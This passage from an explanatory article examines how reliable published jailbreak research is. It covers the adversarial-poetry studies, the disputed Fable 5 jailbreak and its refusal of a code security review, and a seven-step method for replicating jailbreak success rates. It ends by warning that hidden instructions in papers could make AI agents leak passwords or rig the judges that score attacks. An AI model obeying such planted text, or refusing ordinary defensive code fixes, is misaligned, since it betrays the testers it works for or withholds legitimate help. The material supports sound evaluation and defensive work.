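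They then used 30 pairs of poems and prose requests to test which features of a poem matter. Removing the rhyme turned five of the 30 successful poems into failures. Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven of the 30 refusals into successes, but in all seven cases the cause was a change in wording rather than the rhyme itself. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that models are trained to treat as warning signs. Moving the explicit words back into the poems and out of the prose changed the outcomes, but swapping in moderately neutral words did not.

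Bisconti and colleagues concluded that poetic form was enough to get past safety training, but part of the effect may come from hiding alarming words, which is an old idea. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose requests on average. A fairer control would be ordinary prose of the same length with the same substitute words. Sorokoletova and colleagues themselves think that many small irregularities add up, and they tested only one fairly small model. The lab's later paper, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), reports that folktales worked slightly better than poems, another sign that verse isn't essential.

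### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Outsiders also had trouble checking a jailbreak that led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The case shows how people disagree about an attack's severity, but it isn't evidence about the reliability of preprints, because public accounts don't link the jailbreak to arXiv.

On 12 June, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, wrote that Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report about a jailbreak that opened access to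 Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about China's access to the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also named Amazon as the apparent source in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (2026), but called the jailbreak narrow.

Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get some restricted information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had also seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

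A written report did exist. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped to establish bug bounties, said that Anthropic had shown it to her privately and that she was the only outside expert to have read it. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* calls it a third-party research paper, but nothing suggests that it had been posted publicly.

Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris's description of the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and in several manual steps turned the output into scripts that test the fixes. Moussouris objected that this was ordinary defensive work and, according to Techzine, that no jailbreak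 had occurred.

Whether she is right depends on whether Fable 5 should have refused to fix the code. A fix reveals where the flaw is, and a script that tests a fix may be close to one that attacks the unfixed program. The planted flaws are also better evidence of ability than the known ones, which could have been in the model's training data. But programmers routinely need to fix security flaws. If other models could do the same work, blocking Fable 5 would deprive defenders of a tool without hindering attackers much.

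Neither side's account is independent. Anthropic wanted to get its models back on the market and did its own comparison with other models, while the government's technical case is known mainly secondhand. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called for an end to the restrictions. But if only Moussouris had read the report, the others were objecting to the policy and couldn't confirm her reading of the experiment.

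The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after about two weeks, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests in question, and the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. This made the product less useful, even though Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor.

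### How a wrong number gets corrected

A preprint is easiest for its own authors to correct, because they can post a new version, as Liu and colleagues did for their paper on privacy attacks. Bisconti and colleagues could fix the conflict between "18 times" and "three times" in a few minutes. Rewriting a claim that made the news is harder, because the authors would have to give up the most quotable part of their paper.

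Withdrawal suits a paper whose data are wrong or whose authors had no right to post it. It is less suitable for most of the overstated claims described so far. The Scots Gaelic paper, for example, had no false result, and a more careful abstract would have been enough.

Other researchers can publish a critical paper. Souly and colleagues did so within months of the Scots Gaelic preprint, and Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues have also criticised how attack papers measure success. Each criticism was part of a paper with a larger purpose, such as a new benchmark or a theory of measurement. A researcher who has only found that one attack doesn't work may have trouble turning that finding into a paper.

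A proposed conference track for refutations would give them their own venue, with reviewers who expect them. It could also help critics who only recalculate another paper's tables, because arXiv's moderators might class their work as a position paper and not post it until it has been peer reviewed. The track wouldn't help when prompts are secret or models have been discontinued, because its reviewers couldn't rerun those experiments either.

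Blogs can correct claims faster than follow-up research does. Schneier blogged about the poetry paper on 28 November 2025 and added a link to a rebuttal on 7 December. The lab's own evidence that vocabulary mattered more than rhyme came out the following May. A paper that criticizes another is a separate entry on arXiv, so someone who looks up the original may never see it. Later corrections also don't change the news stories and incident databases that already contain the original figure.

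## How should a red-teamer test an attack paper before relying on it?

Corrections often don't reach readers of the original paper, so a red-teamer has to check a published success rate before relying on it. How much work this takes depends on what the result is for.

One confirmed success is enough to show that a product has a flaw, even if the paper's success rate is badly wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues don't aim their criticism of success rates at this use. Ranking two models, or deciding that one is safe enough to release, requires a valid success rate, and measuring one takes the seven steps below.

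Suppose a new preprint describes another way of rewording dessert requests. The researchers report a 90% success rate on 50 requests to a small recipe model. Anyone can download that model, so the second supermarket can repeat the experiment without the permission it would need to attack a competitor's assistant.

### 1. Read for the threat model and the counting rule

The abstract gives only the 90%. According to the methods section, the researchers made up to ten tries per request and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. Promptfoo gives a formula for turning such a rate back into a rate per try:

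p = 1 − (1 − best-of-K rate)^(1/K)

1 − (1 − 0.90)^(1/10) = 21%

The 21% rate per try holds if the tries are independent and all requests are equally hard. If some requests are easier than others, the average rate is higher, up to 90% if 45 of the 50 requests worked on every try and the other five never did. The supermarket needs the result of each try to know where in that range the attack falls.

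The methods section should also explain what the attacker needs, and an hour of reading can save days of testing an attack that no customer could carry out. Customers can't change the assistant's temperature, for example, so an attack that depends on a high temperature isn't worth testing on it. This attack needs only ten ordinary messages, and the supermarket allows ten refusals before it blocks an account, so a customer could send them all.

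### 2. Look for code, saved responses and later versions

A red-teamer can check the paper's arXiv page, code and saved model responses in minutes. The arXiv page shows whether there is a newer version, and the code may include settings that the paper leaves out. The saved responses are even more useful, because the tester can read what the researchers counted as successes before paying to generate new ones. If most of those responses don't contain what the attack was meant to elicit, the tester may decide not to test it further.

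In this case, the researchers released their code but not the responses. The second version of the paper also lowers the reported success rate from 94% to 90%, which someone working from an old copy would miss.

### 3. Repeat the paper's own experiment

If a red-teamer first tries the attack on their own product and it fails, they can't tell whether the product resists the attack or the code is broken.

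The supermarket uses the paper's model, requests, number of tries and judge, and counts successes on 43 of the 50 requests, or 86%. The Wilson interval is 74% to 93%, which includes the published 90%, so the code seems to work.

The researchers stopped at the first success for each request, but the supermarket collects all ten responses to each one, 500 in total. The judge accepts 150 of them, a success rate of 30% per try. Some requests are evidently easier than others, which the 21% estimate didn't allow for.

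If the paper's model is no longer available, the tester can use the closest available one. This is a weaker check on the code, because a lower success rate may come from the change of model.

### 4. Send the unmodified requests just as often

The supermarket then sends the 50 requests without the rewording, again ten times each and with the same settings. The judge accepts at least one response for 15 requests, or 30%. All 15 had also succeeded with the rewording, so the rewording added 28 successful requests, a gain of 56 percentage points. With only one try, the unmodified requests succeeded 4% of the time, and using that rate as the baseline would have put the gain at 82 points.

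This baseline requires another 500 responses and shows how much of the success rate comes from repetition. A high baseline can also mean that the requests are harmless or the judge accepts too much. Promptfoo recommends running it before any attack. That makes sense for a tester on a small budget, because a baseline close to the published rate may make the other steps unnecessary.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a tougher comparison because it changes the text at random on each try. If the new rewording does no better than random changes, it adds little to a scanner that already includes them.

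### 5. Switch to the product and its own rules

The staff now write 100 requests that their own policy clearly forbids, leaving out borderline cases such as fruit salad. They test the whole product, including its filters and standing instructions, because that is what customers use. They try each request ten times with the rewording and ten times without it, for a total of 2,000 responses. The judge counts successes on 40 requests with the rewording and 12 without it.

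The supermarket changed both the model and the requests, so it can't tell how much each contributed to the drop from 86% to 40%. It could find out by running the paper's 50 requests on its own assistant, which would mean collecting another 500 responses. It doesn't need to if it only wants to know its own risk.

The judge may also make different mistakes on the new model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose rule-based and GPT-4 judges both often mistook a safe kind of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. This rarely happened with other models. They also cite HarmBench's developers, who found that measured success rates fall as responses get longer, so a tester should keep the same length limit in every run.

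### 6. Read a sample of the responses

Two employees read every response the judge accepted, without knowing whether it came from a reworded request. They confirm success on a request if at least one response to it contains a real dessert recipe.

| Test | Reworded requests | Unmodified requests |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 90% | not reported |
| Paper's model and requests, according to the judge | 86% | 30% |
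| Paper's model and requests, according to people | 54% | 8% |
| Supermarket's assistant and requests, according to the judge | 40% | 12% |
| Supermarket's assistant and requests, according to people | 24% | 3% |

The judge may also have missed some desserts. The employees found no dessert for 76 of the reworded requests to the supermarket's assistant. They pick 19 of these at random, read all ten responses to each and find one dessert the judge missed. This suggests that the judge missed a dessert for about four of the 76 requests, but a sample of 19 allows only a rough guess.

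They read about 440 responses in total. Souly and colleagues paid about $1.80 per response for labels, and at that rate the reading would cost about $800. It may well be the most expensive step. It also changes the result the most, since reading the responses from the paper's model lowers the success rate by 32 points.

The supermarket could now defend this statement: "We tried each of 100 forbidden requests ten times. The version of our assistant we tested gave a dessert recipe for at least 24 of them with the rewording, and for three without it."

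The confidence interval for the 24% rate is 17% to 33%, if the 100 requests are typical of what customers might ask. The supermarket got nearly the same rate with the researchers' judge, so the result doesn't show that they miscounted. It also doesn't show that the assistant is safer than the paper's model, because the two received different requests.

The 24 confirmed requests are more than enough to report a flaw. Approving a release is harder, because the supermarket also has to test other attacks and decide what failure rate it can accept. It should set that limit before seeing the results, when it is less tempted to choose a convenient one.

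### 7. Keep what is needed to repeat the test

Nguyen and colleagues list the records another researcher would need. For the target model, these include the exact version, system instructions, generation settings and random seeds. The tester should also save every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, as well as the judge's version, instructions and threshold for success.

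Such records let people find and fix errors later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the saved data they had weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. If the supermarket writes down only "24%" and measures 10% after a repair, nobody will know whether the repair worked or someone changed the judge.

Saving the records costs little, but they contain working jailbreaks and possibly harmful responses, so the owner has to restrict access to them.

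### Three published checklists

Promptfoo suggests asking nine questions about any published success rate:

1. Does it count single attempts, requests or categories of request?
2. How many tries did each request get?
3. Did the attack stop at the first success?
4. What were the temperature and other generation settings?
5. Are the requests public, and how did the researchers decide they were harmful?
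6. Which policy defines harm, and what is its date?
7. Which model was the judge, and how often does it make mistakes?
8. Does the average give equal weight to each request or to each category?
9. What is the success rate without a jailbreak?

If a paper doesn't answer these questions, Promptfoo advises treating its rate as a rough indication and not comparing it with others.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare only rates that measure comparable things, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues give a much longer list that includes most of these recommendations.

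All three call for a clear definition of success, requests that break a stated policy, and evidence of the judge's accuracy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Promptfoo's article draws on the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues cite both.

Promptfoo's list is the quickest to use, but it doesn't cover what access the attacker has, although the article's full title mentions a shared threat model. It also leaves out whether the baseline got as many tries as the attack and how uncertain the success rate is. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in their paper for giving both the same number of tries, but they don't include this in their four recommendations, which also leave out code and exact model versions.

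Nguyen and colleagues include the equal baseline and ask researchers to repeat the whole experiment. Their list is the best guide to what to save, but it doesn't rank the items by importance, and a small team may not manage all of them. Their own study didn't manage all of them either. They acknowledge that it had no repeated runs and no independent check of its main judge.

None of the lists includes checking for a later version of the paper or testing the attack on one's own product. The lists are mainly for people who write or compare papers, so someone who wants to reuse an attack needs to add both steps.

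### Shared benchmarks and tools

JailbreakBench can save a tester much of the work in steps 2 and 3. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues archive prompts and responses to give researchers a stable basis for comparison (*JailbreakBench*, 2024). Anyone who submits an attack to JailbreakBench must include its prompts. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the archive includes prompts from PAIR, GCG and the website JailbreakChat.

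The archive's description, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, gives a sample entry for PAIR. It contains the prompt, the response and the judge's verdict, and records that the search made 30 queries and needed five to succeed. If testers have the number of queries needed for every request, they can estimate how often the attack would succeed with a lower query limit without rerunning it. They can also try a new judge on the saved responses.

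The prompts stored in JailbreakBench's archive are still good for checking old results, but they are a poor test of a 2026 model. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms still listed a version from 13 June 2024 as the latest release of JailbreakBench's software.

Researchers were still using HarmBench's list of requests and its judge in 2026, which makes it easier to compare a new result with other studies. But the list has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests. A tester should add new requests based on the product's own policy.

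MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* measures how much a model's safety score falls under attack, a drop it calls the Resilience Gap. MLCommons reports that all 39 models scored lower under attack than in the ordinary safety test. This is useful evidence that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't help anyone choose between models, because MLCommons doesn't name them. MLCommons also keeps the attack prompts secret and warns that the judge's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

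MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead published version 0.7, a method for building such tests, and said this was not a benchmark release. It describes version 0.5 as a draft release.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe a new method in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They sort attacks by how they manipulate the model and give each prompt exactly one category. They then test every request with and without the attack and report results for each category. The categories could help a red-teamer notice, for example, that a scanner has twenty role-play attacks but hardly any attacks that encode the request. Contributors include employees of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so some of them may be designing a test of their own employers' models.

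The method covers only single-message attacks. In a 2026 report on 15 models, Cisco found that the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in conversations, while the rate for Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. A good result on a single-message test is therefore weak evidence about conversations.

In June 2026, the security company SpecterOps released Jailbreaker, a free tool for running these tests. Testers can run a baseline next to each attack and repeat a whole set of requests after changing the product (Gupta, 2026). The tool stores the original request, final prompt, model settings, response and score together, which covers much of step 7. It includes PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. Jailbreaker has a ready-made interface, whereas PyRIT offers components for people who want to program their own tests.

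Gupta works for SpecterOps, and he bases his claim that the tool "pulls ahead" of PyRIT for many everyday users on its convenience. He gives no error rates for its judge and doesn't compare its attacks' success rates with the published ones. The tool also lets a model judge its own responses, which is risky because language models tend to favour their own output. A tester still has to choose a separate judge, check it by hand and make sure the baseline gets enough tries.

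*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models, tested under identical conditions, by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Cost is often more useful to a company than a success rate, since an attack that always works may still be too expensive for most attackers.

### When software agents read the paper

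AI agents can turn a paper into code in about half an hour, but they have to read text and code written by strangers. Language models can't reliably distinguish text they should analyse from instructions they should follow, so a hidden sentence in a paper or a comment in its code could lead an agent to approve a faulty program or send the tester's passwords to someone else.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues warn that malicious instructions in a paper or code repository could influence their planner, coder or auditor agents. They recommend treating both sources as untrusted input, inspecting code in an isolated environment and checking the agents' intermediate work more strictly. They leave these protections to future work. They report no such attacks, so it is unclear how often they happen.

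Even an honest jailbreak paper can cause trouble for an agent that reads it, because it may print prompts designed to make language models ignore their rules. arXiv's moderators are also unlikely to notice instructions hidden in a paper.

The supermarket should run the agent and any downloaded code on an isolated machine with no customer data or valuable passwords. It should be able to contact only the models needed for the test, and spending on them should be limited. These precautions are also sensible when a person runs the code, because a repository can contain ordinary malware.

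An agent that has followed a hidden instruction might also tamper with the test in ways that are harder to notice, such as weakening the attack or changing the judge so that the supermarket's assistant appears to resist every request. Repeating the paper's own experiment would probably expose a weakened attack, unless the agent also invents the results. Someone should therefore count the successes again from the saved responses, using a program that the agent didn't write.
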